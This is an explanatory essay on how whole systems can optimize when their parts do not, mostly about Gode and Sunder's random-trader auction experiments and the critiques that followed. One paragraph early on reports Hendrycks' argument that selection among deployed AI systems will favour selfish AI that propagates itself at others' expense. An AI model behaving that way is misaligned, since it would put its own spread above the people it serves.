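# System-Level Optimization from Parts That Do Not Optimize

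## What it means for a whole to optimize when its parts do not

Some systems reach high values of a measurable quantity even though none of their parts aims at it. Economists study this in markets and biologists in populations and insect colonies, and AI researchers ask whether training shapes models in a similar way. A well-known case is an auction in which buyers and sellers both quote prices. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the human traders with programs that quoted random prices, barring only quotes at which a trader would lose money. The programs had no memory and learned nothing. According to Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, the market still captured about 99 percent of the possible gains from trade, virtually the same share as human traders captured with the same supply and demand.

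Gode and Sunder wrote of "aggregate rationality". That phrase covers several different claims about the market as a whole, and evidence for one may not support another. We need a few definitions to separate them.

### Terms

A component is a part of a system whose own behaviour is under discussion, such as a trader in a market, an ant in a colony, a firm in an industry, or a pattern of behaviour inside an AI model. System-level optimization occurs when the whole system reliably reaches high values of some measurable quantity, and does so again after conditions change. Under this definition, the components may pursue that quantity, something else, or nothing.

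A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. Most actions can lead to more than one outcome, so decision theorists work with expected utility, which weights the utility U of each outcome o by its probability given the action a, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

If a walk is worth 10 to someone in dry weather and 0 in rain, a 70 percent chance of dry weather gives the walk an expected utility of 7. Nozick (1994), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, distinguishes this version of expected utility from a causal one, in which the probabilities reflect only what the action brings about. The two agree in most ordinary decisions.

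A coherent maximizer is an agent whose choices across situations are all consistent with maximizing the expected value of one utility function. Any single choice fits some utility function, namely one that ranks the chosen option highest, but a set of choices may fit none. Someone who always takes tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea would need U(tea) > U(coffee) > U(juice) > U(tea), which no numbers can satisfy.

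Selection keeps, copies or enriches some variants and removes others according to results. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals vary, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. Lewontin stated these principles without mentioning genes and applied them to molecules, cells and whole populations as well as to organisms. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, restates them for AI systems as variation, retention and differential fitness. Retention is a weaker requirement than reproduction, because each version only has to resemble the one before it, whether through copying, imitation or reuse of the same training data.

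In reinforcement learning, an AI model tries out behaviour, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers choose how to compute the reward but do not write the behaviour that earns it.

### A high score, a return after disturbance, a consistent set of goals

People who say a system optimizes may mean that it scores high on some quantity, that it steers back to a high score when something disturbs it, or that it has one consistent set of goals across situations.

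A high score is the easiest of these to establish, but it means little on its own. The AI researcher Daniel Filan gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water molecules inside a bottle. The arrangements with every molecule inside are a small fraction of all possible arrangements. Under a definition that requires only an improbable result, the cap would be an optimizer, which seems absurd.

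Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, avoids this by defining an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve from any configuration in a large set, the basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so despite perturbations along the way. The bottle does not qualify, because its target set is no smaller than its basin and a molecule that someone moves outside has no tendency to return. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify either, since nudging one changes where they all come to rest. Nor does a satellite, which stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it.

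Flint's simplest positive example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It stores an estimate x, measures the error as (x² − 2)², and repeatedly moves x a small step down the slope of that error:

x ← x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

The estimate starts at 1.0 and climbs to 1.414. If someone overwrites it with 3 while the program is running, later steps bring it back to 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Not every estimate leads to 1.414, although Flint takes the basin to include every number the computer can represent. An estimate of −1 settles on −1.414, and an estimate of 100 jumps to about −3,900 in one step and then moves ever farther away.

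A tree also passes the test. It keeps growing towards its full size after losing a branch, and may sprout a new trunk if cut down at the base. Yet no part of the tree optimizes the rest. Flint uses "duality" for how far an observer can separate an engine of optimization from the object it optimizes. A robot moving a vase has a great deal of duality and a tree has none, so a market of random traders, if it optimizes at all, is much more like the tree.

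Two other measures help compare systems. Robustness is the range of disturbances that a system can absorb. A ball in a valley rolls back to the bottom after a push, but a barrier across the slope will stop it. If the system also includes a robot whose goal is to get the ball down, the ball gets past the barrier too. Retargetability is how easily a tiny change gives the system a new target. Flipping one sign in the robot's code could send the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest, but no tiny change to the valley would do that.

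The research-agenda page *Defining optimization* still lists the search for a definition among its core problems, so Flint's account does not settle the matter, but it does raise a question that the auction result leaves open, which is whether the market would recover from a disturbance. Capturing 99 percent of the gains is a high score, but the result covers only one pattern of supply and demand. An experimenter would have to disturb the market, for instance by withdrawing sellers or shifting the buyers' values halfway through, and see whether efficiency recovers. Efficiency also comes in degrees, so anyone applying Flint's definition has to decide what level counts as reaching the target.

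Whether a system has goals at all is more contested. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, proposed to settle the question by prediction. One can predict an object's behaviour from its physics, or from what its designer built it to do. One can also adopt what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating the object as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and predicting that it will act on them. On his view, if this works reliably over a wide range of behaviour, the object has beliefs and desires, and there is no deeper fact to look for.

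The worry is that the method works for everything. Dennett's own example is a lectern, which one could describe as desiring above all to stay where it is. The prediction that it will stay there always comes true, but we learn nothing from it, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and picked the desire to match. Descriptions of markets or colonies as maximizers risk being just as uninformative whenever someone chooses the utility function after seeing the data.

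Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, asks whether attributing goals to organisms is a matter of objective fact, an anthropomorphic bias or a valuable heuristic. Dennett leans towards objective fact, because although we choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, its success does not depend on us. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone. They would still miss something real, namely that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an AI alignment writer's reading of Dennett, also treats goal attributions as objective, but only relative to a given observer.

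In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett sets a stricter condition, that talk of goals is justified only when it unifies behaviour that no single mechanism explains. For example, an animal may seek food in many different ways in response to many different cues. A thermostat does badly by this standard because one mechanism accounts for every closing of its switch. The random-trader market also does badly if the auction's rules account for its prices. Bennett's condition seems more useful here because it gives a reason to look at the mechanism before attributing a goal to the whole.

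Predicting a system successfully with the intentional stance, even in every case, would not show that it is a coherent maximizer. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward to fit the case. He holds that where people deceive themselves or seem to believe contradictory things, there may be no fact about exactly what they want, yet people can still be predicted as agents. Coherence requires more, because one utility function, fixed in advance, has to fit choices in situations that were not used to choose it. Coherence also doesn't guarantee a high score on the quantity an observer measures, since a chess program built to lose as fast as possible could be perfectly coherent and would win almost no games.

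### Rules of interaction and selection

If the parts do not aim at the quantity, something else must explain its high value. Nozick divides such explanations into two kinds. In an equilibrium process, each part adjusts to local conditions, which changes its neighbours' conditions, until the adjustments add up to a pattern. In a filtering process, a filter eliminates whatever does not fit the pattern.

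The same division also applies here, with one change. Random traders do not adjust to anything, so the broader heading is rules of interaction, such as an auction that pairs the highest bid with the lowest ask. In Lewontin's example of selection, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and the strain that divides faster makes up more and more of the population.

Rules of interaction can make the whole succeed without changing any component. A random trader taken out of the auction still just produces random numbers. Selection changes which components there are, and the survivors keep their advantage when moved, at least to similar surroundings. Lewontin describes experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues in which RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, copied itself in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. Copying errors produced mutants, including one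 that resisted a chemical inhibitor. With the inhibitor present, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0. At those rates, the ratio of mutant to original would grow about 40,000 times in one hour. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every 1.0 minutes, so the mutant had no advantage.

Real cases often mix the two. Nozick observes that the pattern some entities produce by adjusting to each other may act as a filter on others. The economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman had such a mixture in mind when they argued that competition removes unprofitable firms and leaves survivors that look like profit maximizers. Nozick also asks, in a footnote, which decentralized processes competing inside one person would produce a relatively coherent decision-maker. That question links the two sources to the claim about consistent goals, since a process that produces high scores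 does not necessarily produce such a decision-maker.

### Four questions for any case

1. What quantity is high, and who chose it? Economists chose efficiency for the auction, and Sunder notes that it measures total gains and not how the participants share them. Under selection, different levels can favour different things. In one mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*, abnormal particles inside the cell outbreed the normal ones, but a mould with only the abnormal kind dies.

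2. What do the components do? "Random" can mislead. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* argues that Gode and Sunder's programs are more rational than their name suggests, because their behaviour improves utility even though it does not maximize it. A trader that never accepts a loss already contributes something.

3. Which rule or filter carries information about that quantity? If the quantity is reliably high, some step in the process has to depend on it, or on something that varies with it. In the test tube that step is copying speed. In the auction it is harder to find: *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the original results and traced them to a subtle assumption about the market's rules that had gone unnoticed.

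4. What happens when conditions change? A component that pursues the quantity can look for another route to it, while one that merely suited the old conditions, like the resistant RNA, loses its edge. New conditions can also expose a high score that depended on one fortunate set-up.

The most disputed application of these ideas is the prediction that reinforcement learning and competition among deployed AI systems will select for coherent maximizers. The reasoning is that an agent whose choices fit no single utility function will lose out to one whose choices do. Hendrycks argues that selection will act on deployed systems because companies and governments will adopt and copy the most effective agents, but expects it to favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that propagates an AI system at the expense of others.

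## Random traders in a simulated auction

Gode and Sunder ran their random programs in a continuous double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers can both quote prices at any time. A buyer's quote is a bid, and a seller's quote is an ask. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (Niu and Parsons, 2018) states that the New York Stock Exchange and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange use variants of this auction. In the usual laboratory version, a new bid must be higher than the current best bid, and a new ask must be lower than the current best ask. As soon as a bid reaches an ask, the two traders exchange one unit at the price that was quoted first. In many experiments, the trade also cancels all other quotes, and bidding restarts for the next unit.

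### Supply, demand and efficiency

Each buyer has a private value, which is what a unit of the good is worth to that buyer, and each seller has a private cost of supplying a unit. In a laboratory, the experimenter assigns these numbers. A buyer earns the value minus the price paid, and a seller earns the price minus the cost. Traders see only their own numbers.

Suppose a market has two buyers, who value the good at 10 and 4, and two sellers, whose costs are 2 and 9. Each can trade one unit. Sorting the values from highest to lowest gives the demand curve (10, then 4), and sorting the costs from lowest to highest gives the supply curve (2, then 9). At a competitive equilibrium price, buyers want as many units as sellers will supply. Any price between 4 and 9 is an equilibrium price in this market, because only the first buyer then wants to buy and only the first seller wants to sell. Economists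 call these two traders intra-marginal and the two who stay out at the equilibrium price extra-marginal.

A trade creates a surplus equal to the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. The price only divides it. If the first buyer and the first seller trade at 6, each gains 4, and if they trade at 8, the buyer gains 2 and the seller 6, but the total is 8 either way. Allocative efficiency compares the total with the best possible total:

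efficiency = (sum of all traders' actual profits) / (largest possible sum of profits)

The largest possible total surplus in this market is 8, from a single trade. Suppose that the buyer who values the good at 4 trades with the cheap seller first, for a surplus of 2. The other buyer can still buy from the expensive seller, for a surplus of 1. Together, these two trades produce a surplus of only 3, so efficiency is 37.5 percent. A market can therefore lose most of its potential gains even when every trade is profitable for both sides.

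### Smith's laboratory markets

In 1948 the economist Edward Chamberlin ran an early classroom market in which buyers and sellers met at random and haggled in private. Prices were volatile, and the traders captured only a fraction of the available surplus. Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, changed the rules so that everybody could see the quotes and trades, as on an organised exchange.

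Duffy's survey of agent-based models and human-subject experiments describes the first of Smith's sessions, which had eleven buyers and eleven sellers, each with one unit to trade. The equilibrium was six trades at $2.00. The first trade was at $1.70 and the second at $1.80, and the first period ended after five trades, all below $2.00. Over the next four periods, with the same values and costs, prices and the number of trades moved steadily closer to the equilibrium. Later experimenters have repeated this result many times, even with only three to five traders on each side.

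Smith measured the distance from equilibrium with a convergence coefficient, which is the typical deviation of trade prices p from the equilibrium price p₀, as a percentage of p₀:

α = (100 / p₀) × √(average of (p − p₀)²)

The coefficient would have been zero if every trade in Smith's market had been at exactly $2.00, and 15 if every trade had been 30 cents away from that price.

Smith's result was surprising because no participant had the information needed to work out the equilibrium. The standard theory explains how a market reaches equilibrium by imagining an auctioneer who calls out trial prices and lets nobody trade until supply matches demand. Smith's traders had no such auctioneer, and they made trades at prices away from the equilibrium along the way. The traders' own abilities might have explained the result, since people want to earn money, remember past prices and adjust. Alternatively,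 the auction's rules might have been mostly responsible. An experiment with human traders cannot easily separate these explanations, because the experimenter cannot switch off people's memory or their wish to earn money.

### Random programs in place of people

Gode and Sunder came to their test of this partly by accident. After the stock market crash of 1987, which the press and most official investigations blamed on computerised trading, Sunder began to teach a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. The students first traded by keyboard in a double auction with six buyers and six sellers. The theoretical equilibrium price was between $82 and $86, and trades soon settled in the low eighties. The students then wrote programs to trade in their place. These programs had little in common with each other or with the way the students had traded by hand. Prices in the program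 auction began near $100, the middle of the permitted range, and also settled between $82 and $86, although they stayed more volatile.

The students wanted to compete against a program by their teacher, so Gode and Sunder wrote one. Its strategy was one line of code. A seller asked a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and its value, with all prices in the range equally likely. Gode and Sunder filled a market with twelve copies of the program. Prices varied more than in the other two markets but still came close to the equilibrium, and efficiency was about the same as with people. Sunder recalls that they were convinced the software was at fault. They searched it for months and found many bugs, but fixing them did not change the result.

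The published experiment compared three groups of traders. Two were random programs, which Gode and Sunder called zero-intelligence traders. The unconstrained version could quote any price up to 200, even one at which it would lose money. The constrained version was the one-line program, whose limits on bids and asks prevented it from trading at a loss. The third group was graduate business students.

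*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reviews the design of Gode and Sunder's experiment. Each market had six buyers and six sellers, although Duffy notes that one of the human markets had an extra buyer. Traders with several units had to trade them in order, buyers starting with their most valuable unit and sellers with their cheapest. The computer chose at random which program made the next quote. A trading period lasted 30 seconds for programs and four minutes for people. Gode and Sunder ran the experiment under five different patterns of supply and demand, so the result did not depend on a single set of values and costs. Duffy gives the average efficiencies.

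| Traders | Bids | Asks | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained programs | random, 0 to 200 | random, 0 to 200 | 78.3% |
| Constrained programs | random, 0 to the unit's value | random, the unit's cost to 200 | 98.7% |
| Human traders | own choice | own choice | 97.6% |

The no-loss constraint raised efficiency by about 20 percentage points. Replacing the constrained programs with people, who could remember, learn and plan, lowered it by about one point. Gode and Sunder concluded that the auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure and does not depend on the traders' motives, intelligence or learning. Their conclusion treats the no-loss constraint as part of the market's discipline. Gjerstad and Shachat dispute that treatment in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*.

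The evidence on prices is weaker than the evidence on efficiency. With unconstrained programs, prices fluctuated and showed no sign of settling. With constrained programs, prices were widely scattered at the start of each period and then narrowed towards the equilibrium. The programs had no memory, so they could not have learned to do this. Duffy attributes the narrowing to the order in which units leave the market. Buyers with high values and sellers with low costs draw their quotes from wide ranges, so their quotes are the most likely to cross and they tend to trade early. The remaining units have values and costs closer to the equilibrium price, which leaves less room for trades far from it. When the next period begins, all the units return and prices scatter again. With human traders, prices stayed near the equilibrium from one period to the next once they had reached it.

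People also did better on a measure called profit dispersion, which asks whether each trader gets the profit that it would have made at the equilibrium price. If aᵢ is trader i's actual profit, πᵢ its equilibrium profit and n the number of traders, the measure is

profit dispersion = √( Σ (aᵢ − πᵢ)² / n )

A market can be perfectly efficient and still have high profit dispersion. In the four-trader market, a trade between the right two traders at 9.50 is fully efficient, but it gives the seller 7.50 and the buyer only 0.50. The random market matched the human traders on total surplus, but Gode and Sunder reported that the constrained programs had higher dispersion, as *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) points out. Ladley adds that dispersion fell slightly over successive periods in the human markets but not in the random ones, which suggests that memory or strategy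 affects who gets the gains.

### The four-trader market, worked through

The small market with buyer values of 10 and 4 and seller costs of 2 and 9 shows why random quotes do so well. Each buyer bids a random number between 0 and its value, and each seller asks a random number between its cost and 12. In every round, everyone still in the market submits a quote, and the highest bid meets the lowest ask. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, those two trade and leave. Otherwise, everyone draws new numbers. The rounds continue until no profitable trade remains.

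The best outcome requires the high-value buyer to trade with the low-cost seller. Two other first trades are possible. In one of them the low-value buyer buys from the low-cost seller. For that to happen, the low-value buyer's bid, b, has to be above the other buyer's bid, which has a probability of b/10, and above the low-cost seller's ask, which has a probability of (b − 2)/10 if b is more than 2. Averaging over all possible values of b gives the chance in any one round:

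∫ from 2 to 4 of (1/4) × (b/10) × ((b − 2)/10) db = 1/60, or about 1.7%

The same method gives a probability of 1/225, or about 0.4 percent, for a first trade between the high-value buyer and the high-cost seller. The probability that the right pair trades is about 31.6 percent. In the remaining rounds, roughly two-thirds of the total, nobody trades, and nothing is lost because everyone can try again.

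| First trade | Chance in one round | Share of first trades | Final surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value 10 with cost 2 | 31.6% | 93.7% | 8 |
| Value 4 with cost 2 | 1.7% | 4.9% | 3 |
| Value 10 with cost 9 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 3 |

The first trade is therefore the right one about 94 percent of the time. After a wrong first trade, the two remaining traders eventually make a small profit together, which brings the total surplus to 3. The expected surplus is 0.937 × 8 + 0.063 × 3, or about 7.69, and dividing this by 8 gives an expected efficiency of about 96 percent.

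Without the no-loss constraint, all four traders quote random numbers between 0 and 12. Their quotes no longer depend on their values or costs, so all four pairings are equally likely to trade first. The remaining two traders also trade once their quotes cross, so both buyers get a unit and both sellers supply one, regardless of the order. The total surplus is therefore always (10 + 4) − (2 + 9) = 3, and efficiency is 37.5 percent. Even when the buyer with a value of 10 and the seller with a cost of 2 trade first and create a surplus of 8, the other two then make a trade that loses 5.

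The constraint rules out this last trade, because a buyer who never bids above 4 cannot meet the price of a seller who never asks below 9. Once the right pair has traded, trading stops on its own.

It also makes quotes informative. The low-value buyer never bids more than 4, so it cannot make the highest bid when the high-value buyer bids above 4, which happens 60 percent of the time. Similarly, the high-cost seller cannot make the lowest ask when the low-cost seller asks less than 9, which happens in 70 percent of rounds. The programs quote at random and do not intend to signal anything, but the range of each quote depends on the trader's value or cost, and the auction picks the highest bid and the lowest ask.

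To see how much that ranking contributes, suppose the auction instead picked one buyer and one seller at random in each round and let them trade if their quotes crossed. With the no-loss constraint still in place, the first trade would be the right one about 83 percent of the time, and expected efficiency would be about 89 percent. So in this example the constraint alone raises efficiency from 37.5 to 89 percent, and choosing the best quotes adds another 7 points.

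### Where a market loses surplus

When Gode and Sunder presented their findings at a conference at the University of Arizona, others suggested that the high efficiency might be an artefact of the supply and demand curves they had chosen. Gode and Sunder responded with more simulations and with simple models they could solve exactly. They published an early version of this analysis in 1993 and extended it in *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient?* (1997).

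They identify three ways a market can lose surplus: traders make unprofitable trades, traders miss profitable ones, or extra-marginal traders displace intra-marginal ones.

Traders avoid unprofitable trades if they can refuse an offer and know enough not to accept a loss. The no-loss constraint guarantees this for random traders. Missed trades become rarer when traders can quote repeatedly. If one buyer has a value of 1, one seller has a cost of 0, and both quote random numbers between 0 and 1, the bid is above the ask only half the time. An auction that closed after one round would therefore have an expected efficiency of 50 percent. With enough further rounds, the two are practically certain to trade.

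Displacement is harder to remove. It happens in the four-trader market when the buyer with a value of 4 gets the cheap unit. In principle, this buyer could resell the unit to the one who values it at 10, which would eliminate the loss. *Double Auction Dynamics* (Gode and Sunder, 2003) excludes resale because it is often impractical, for example with services or perishable goods, and because with enough time it would make any market fully efficient, whatever its rules.

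The size of the loss from displacement depends on the extra-marginal traders, whom equilibrium theory can ignore because they do not trade in equilibrium. A simplified auction shows how. One unit is for sale, and the seller accepts the highest bid. One buyer values the unit at 1, and a very large crowd of other buyers values it at β, which is somewhere between 0 and 1. Every buyer bids a random number between zero and its own value. In a crowd this large, somebody will bid almost exactly β, so the high-value buyer loses the unit whenever its own bid is below β. The probability of that is β. The surplus lost when it happens is 1 − β, so

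expected loss = β × (1 − β)

If the crowd values the good at 0.1, displacement wastes 90 percent of the surplus but happens only 10 percent of the time. At 0.9, it wastes only 10 percent but happens 90 percent of the time. The expected loss is 9 percent of the surplus in both cases. It peaks at 25 percent when β = 0.5, so expected efficiency never falls below 75 percent, the same minimum that Sunder reports for a market with binding bids and priority for the highest bid. This trade-off between how often displacement happens and how much surplus it wastes arises even though no trader weighs a better price against the chance of losing the deal.

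Without price priority there is no such minimum. If the seller sold to the first of n + 1 bidders, n of whom belong to the crowd, a member of the crowd would get the unit with probability n/(n + 1). If the crowd were large and hardly valued the good, almost all the surplus would be lost.

In a double auction, the seller also quotes a random ask. A member of the crowd can now get the unit only if both the high-value buyer's bid and the seller's ask are below the crowd's best bid. When the ask is too high for anyone, everyone quotes again, and the high-value buyer gets another chance. Gode and Sunder's full model also has a crowd of outside sellers, each with a cost of 1 − α. If α and β are both zero, outside buyers value the good at nothing and outside sellers have a cost of 1, so neither can take a trade from the others and efficiency is 100 percent. Efficiency is also 100 percent if α and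 β add up to more than 1, because the outsiders can then trade profitably with one another and are no longer extra-marginal. Between these cases, expected efficiency drops to a minimum of about 80 percent with an unlimited number of outsiders, and the minimum is higher when there are fewer.

This minimum applies to an auction that collects everyone's quotes before it matches the best two. The auction in the 1993 experiment made a trade as soon as two quotes crossed, which gives extra-marginal traders a better chance of trading first. Sunder notes that collecting quotes makes the allocation more efficient but slows price discovery.

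Gode and Sunder's 99 percent is well above what the auction's rules guarantee in the worst case, partly because of the supply and demand in their markets. As they later pointed out, when each trader has several units and must trade them in order, few extra-marginal units are on offer early in a period, so these have little chance to displace other units. The shape of the supply and demand curves also matters. One widely used laboratory design, by Vernon Smith and Arlington Williams, has only six extra-marginal units, all with values or costs close to the equilibrium price. Efficiency in that design would be 88 percent even if every possible unit changed hands. It would be 56 percent in a design that Gode and Sunder built to have more extra-marginal units.

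An efficiency score is more informative when compared with what indiscriminate trading would have achieved in the same market. The unconstrained programs in the 1993 experiment provide a rough baseline. They left an average of 21.7 percent of the surplus uncaptured. The constrained programs recovered about 94 percent of that shortfall, and the human traders about 89 percent.

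## What produces the efficiency of random traders

Gode and Sunder credited the auction's rules with nearly all of the efficiency their random programs achieved. Critics have since argued that the traders produce part of that efficiency, that prices in the random market do not really converge, and that the result depends on a rule most readers overlooked. Later researchers have also asked whether random traders could compete successfully against traders that learn.

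### Where the no-loss constraint belongs

Gjerstad and Shachat accept that the constrained programs reached efficient outcomes, but they dispute the explanation. Gode and Sunder called the no-loss constraint a budget constraint and counted it as part of the market's discipline. A buyer who brings an amount of money M to the market cannot pay more than M, so the organizers have a good reason to require that its bid, b, satisfies

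b ≤ M

The programs obeyed a stricter rule, under which a bid could not exceed v, the buyer's value for the unit. A budget constraint produces that rule only with a further condition,

M ≤ v

which means that no buyer may arrive with more money than the good is worth to it. Gjerstad and Shachat see no reason for a market to demand this and no way to enforce it. The organizers do not know anyone's value. They would have to interrogate buyers, search them for extra cash and confiscate it, and a buyer could still get around the rule by lying about its value.

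When a buyer wants several units, a total budget allows losses that a separate limit on each unit prevents. Suppose a buyer values a first unit at 10 and a second at 4. With a total budget of 14, it could pay 14 for the first unit and lose 4. Gode and Sunder's constrained programs could not do this because they had a separate limit for each unit.

Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the constraint is really individual rationality, the game theorists' term for taking part only in trades that leave one no worse off. A buyer that starts with money M and pays b for a unit ends up with M − b in money and a good worth v. It is no worse off if

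M − b + v ≥ M

which simplifies to b ≤ v. On this view, the constrained programs were already looking after their own interests in a minimal way. The unconstrained programs were not, and their market was much less efficient under the same auction rules.

Sunder partly agrees, since he explicitly assumes that traders have the judgment to avoid losses. But he argues that this assumption is far weaker than maximization, so weak that it is almost indistinguishable from a market's own budget and settlement rules.

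In a laboratory, a buyer earns v by handing the unit to the experimenter. The comparison with settlement rules holds only if the buyer has no other money and so cannot settle a purchase at a price above v. Most buyers do have other money. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* cites an auction experiment by Kagel, Harstad and Levin, who expected some people to bid above their values and gave everyone a starting balance to cover losses. Bidders had to stop only when the balance ran out, so the budget and the value were separate limits.

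Gjerstad and Shachat seem right that the constraint belongs to the traders rather than the market. Values are private, so the market's only information about them comes from traders' quotes, and those quotes are informative only because of the constraint.

They claim too much, though, when they call individual rationality both necessary and sufficient for an efficient allocation. In the four-trader market, a wrong first trade left efficiency at 37.5 percent even though nobody traded at a loss.

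To support the claim of sufficiency, Gjerstad and Shachat cite a 1975 theorem by Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter, which states that random proposals eventually lead to an efficient allocation if nobody proposes a trade that would leave them worse off. But *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* notes that the theorem relies on unlimited retrading, which lets traders undo bad pairings. Gode and Sunder's auction does not allow retrading, so it has to prevent bad pairings, which it does by giving priority to the best quotes.

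The traders' limits and the auction's rules together produce the efficiency. The part of Gode and Sunder's claim that holds up is still surprising, because their traders did not maximize, remember or learn.

*Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* finds another behavioural assumption in the rule that buyers must buy their most valuable unit first. It takes an example from the nineteenth-century French engineer Jules Dupuit, in which a household buys water for its basic needs first, valued at 50 francs per hectolitre, and water for a fountain last, valued at 1 franc. A household that buys in this order has ranked its needs and acts on the ranking. Gode and Sunder's programs did not have to rank their units, because the experimenters imposed the order.

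### Prices that narrow but do not settle

Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that prices converge in the random market. They found that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 over 150 periods with random traders, but only 1.70 over periods 6 to 15 of five sessions with human traders. They compare the random market to a wheat exchange where one contract sells for $624, the next for $371 and a third for $736, until the last trade of the day happens to be close to the equilibrium price, and the same thing happens the next day.

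A simple learning model did about as well as people, with a median of 1.74. Each seller in the model looks at which recent quotes other traders accepted, estimates the chance that a buyer will accept each possible ask, and picks the ask with the highest expected profit. Buyers do the same with bids. The model shows that learning can produce steady prices, but because its traders also maximize expected profit, it doesn't show how little learning is enough.

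Random traders' prices narrow within a period, and the usual explanation is that the most profitable units tend to trade early and leave the market. *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand* (Brewer, Huang and colleagues, 1999) tested this explanation in a market where supply and demand never shrank. Whenever somebody traded a unit, the software immediately offered the same value or cost to another participant. With random traders, the scatter of prices then stayed constant over about 1.5 million trades in each market condition tested.

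People's prices still converged. Each of the three human sessions had 16 students, who did not know that the software was recycling the values and costs. In the first session, the variance of prices fell from 85.5 over the first 100 trades to 6.5 over the last 93 before the experimenters changed supply and demand. Nobody announced the change, but prices moved towards the new equilibrium. People must therefore bring something to the market that random traders lack, and Brewer and colleagues leave open what it is.

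### Average prices that miss the equilibrium

Random traders' prices are widely scattered, and *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that their average often differs from the equilibrium price. The difference can be large when supply and demand are asymmetric, and probability theory predicts its size. *Market-Based Systems* (Cliff, 2008), a lecture series, explains why. A trade requires a bid and an ask that cross, so trades happen only at prices where the range of likely bids overlaps the range of likely asks. The average price is correct if the resulting distribution of prices is symmetric around the equilibrium price, but wrong if it is lopsided.

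A simple market shows how large the error can be. Five buyers each value a unit at 10, and ten sellers each have a cost of 2. At any price above 2, all ten sellers want to sell but only five can, so the equilibrium price is 2. In each round, a randomly chosen buyer meets a randomly chosen seller. The buyer bids a random number between 0 and 10, and the seller asks a random number between 2 and 12. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at whichever quote came first, and each is equally likely to be first.

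Among the pairs of quotes that cross, the average bid is 7.33 and the average ask is 4.67, so the average price is 6. With ten buyers and five sellers, the equilibrium price would be 10, but the average price would still be 6 because random quotes do not depend on which side is short. Giving priority to the lowest of several asks would lower the average price, but could not bring it to 2, because no seller asks less than 2 and almost all ask more.

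This market is nevertheless perfectly efficient once all five buyers have traded, because every possible trade creates a surplus of 8. The mispricing affects only how buyers and sellers divide that surplus. Buyers would receive all 8 per trade at the equilibrium price, but at an average price of 6 they receive an average of 4. Cliff and Bruten's criticism therefore undermines Gode and Sunder's claim about prices but not their finding about efficiency.

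### A trader that adjusts its margin

Cliff and Bruten's remedy was a slightly more capable program they called zero-intelligence-plus, or ZIP. *ZIP60* (Cliff, 2006) describes each ZIP trader as having a private limit price λ (its value or cost) and a profit margin μ. A seller asks λ(1 + μ) and a buyer bids λ(1 − μ). The trader changes its margin in response to market events.

A seller raises its margin after a trade at or above its own current price, since it could have asked for more. A seller that still has a unit to sell lowers its margin in two situations:

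- A rival accepts a bid at or below the price that this seller was asking.
- A rival's ask at or below that price finds no buyer.

Buyers follow mirror-image rules. In each case the trader sets a target price, τ, close to the latest quote, with a small random adjustment, and moves its own price, p, part of the way towards it:

new p = p + β × (τ − p)

The learning rate β sets how far the price moves, and another term smooths sudden changes. For example, suppose a seller with a cost of 2 is asking 6 when a rival accepts a bid of 5. With a target of 4.90, a learning rate of 0.3 and no smoothing, the seller's new price is 6 + 0.3 × (4.90 − 6) = 5.67.

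In the market with ten sellers and five buyers, sellers who lose deals keep cutting their prices, and buyers who see cheap trades bid less. Both changes push the price down towards 2. Random traders cannot adjust this way because nothing that happens in the market affects their next quote.

Cliff and Bruten found that prices in ZIP markets were significantly closer to the human data than prices in markets of random traders. A ZIP trader needs to remember only its margin and the smoothing term, and it does not estimate probabilities or calculate a best price. It does better than a random trader because it corrects errors, so getting the average price right seems to require some feedback from the market, but not much.

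### Quotes that disappear after each trade

In Gode and Sunder's auction, every trade cancelled all other quotes, a rule they mentioned in passing as one of three simplifications. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* tests how much this rule matters, using 500 simulations of markets with 200 traders. Each trader wanted to buy or sell one unit and had a random value or cost between 0 and 1.

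| Rule for standing quotes | Average efficiency | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every trade cancels all other quotes | 91.0% | 75.9% | 97.8% |
| Quotes stand until somebody trades on them | 49.7% | 24.6% | 68.4% |

When each trade cancelled the remaining quotes, even the worst run was more efficient than the best run without cancellation. Cancellation helps because it gives traders more chances to quote. Without it, each random trader quotes only once, so a buyer with a value of 10 who happens to bid 1 cannot trade with a seller whose cost is 2. With cancellation, the buyer draws a new bid after the next trade, and it will probably be higher.

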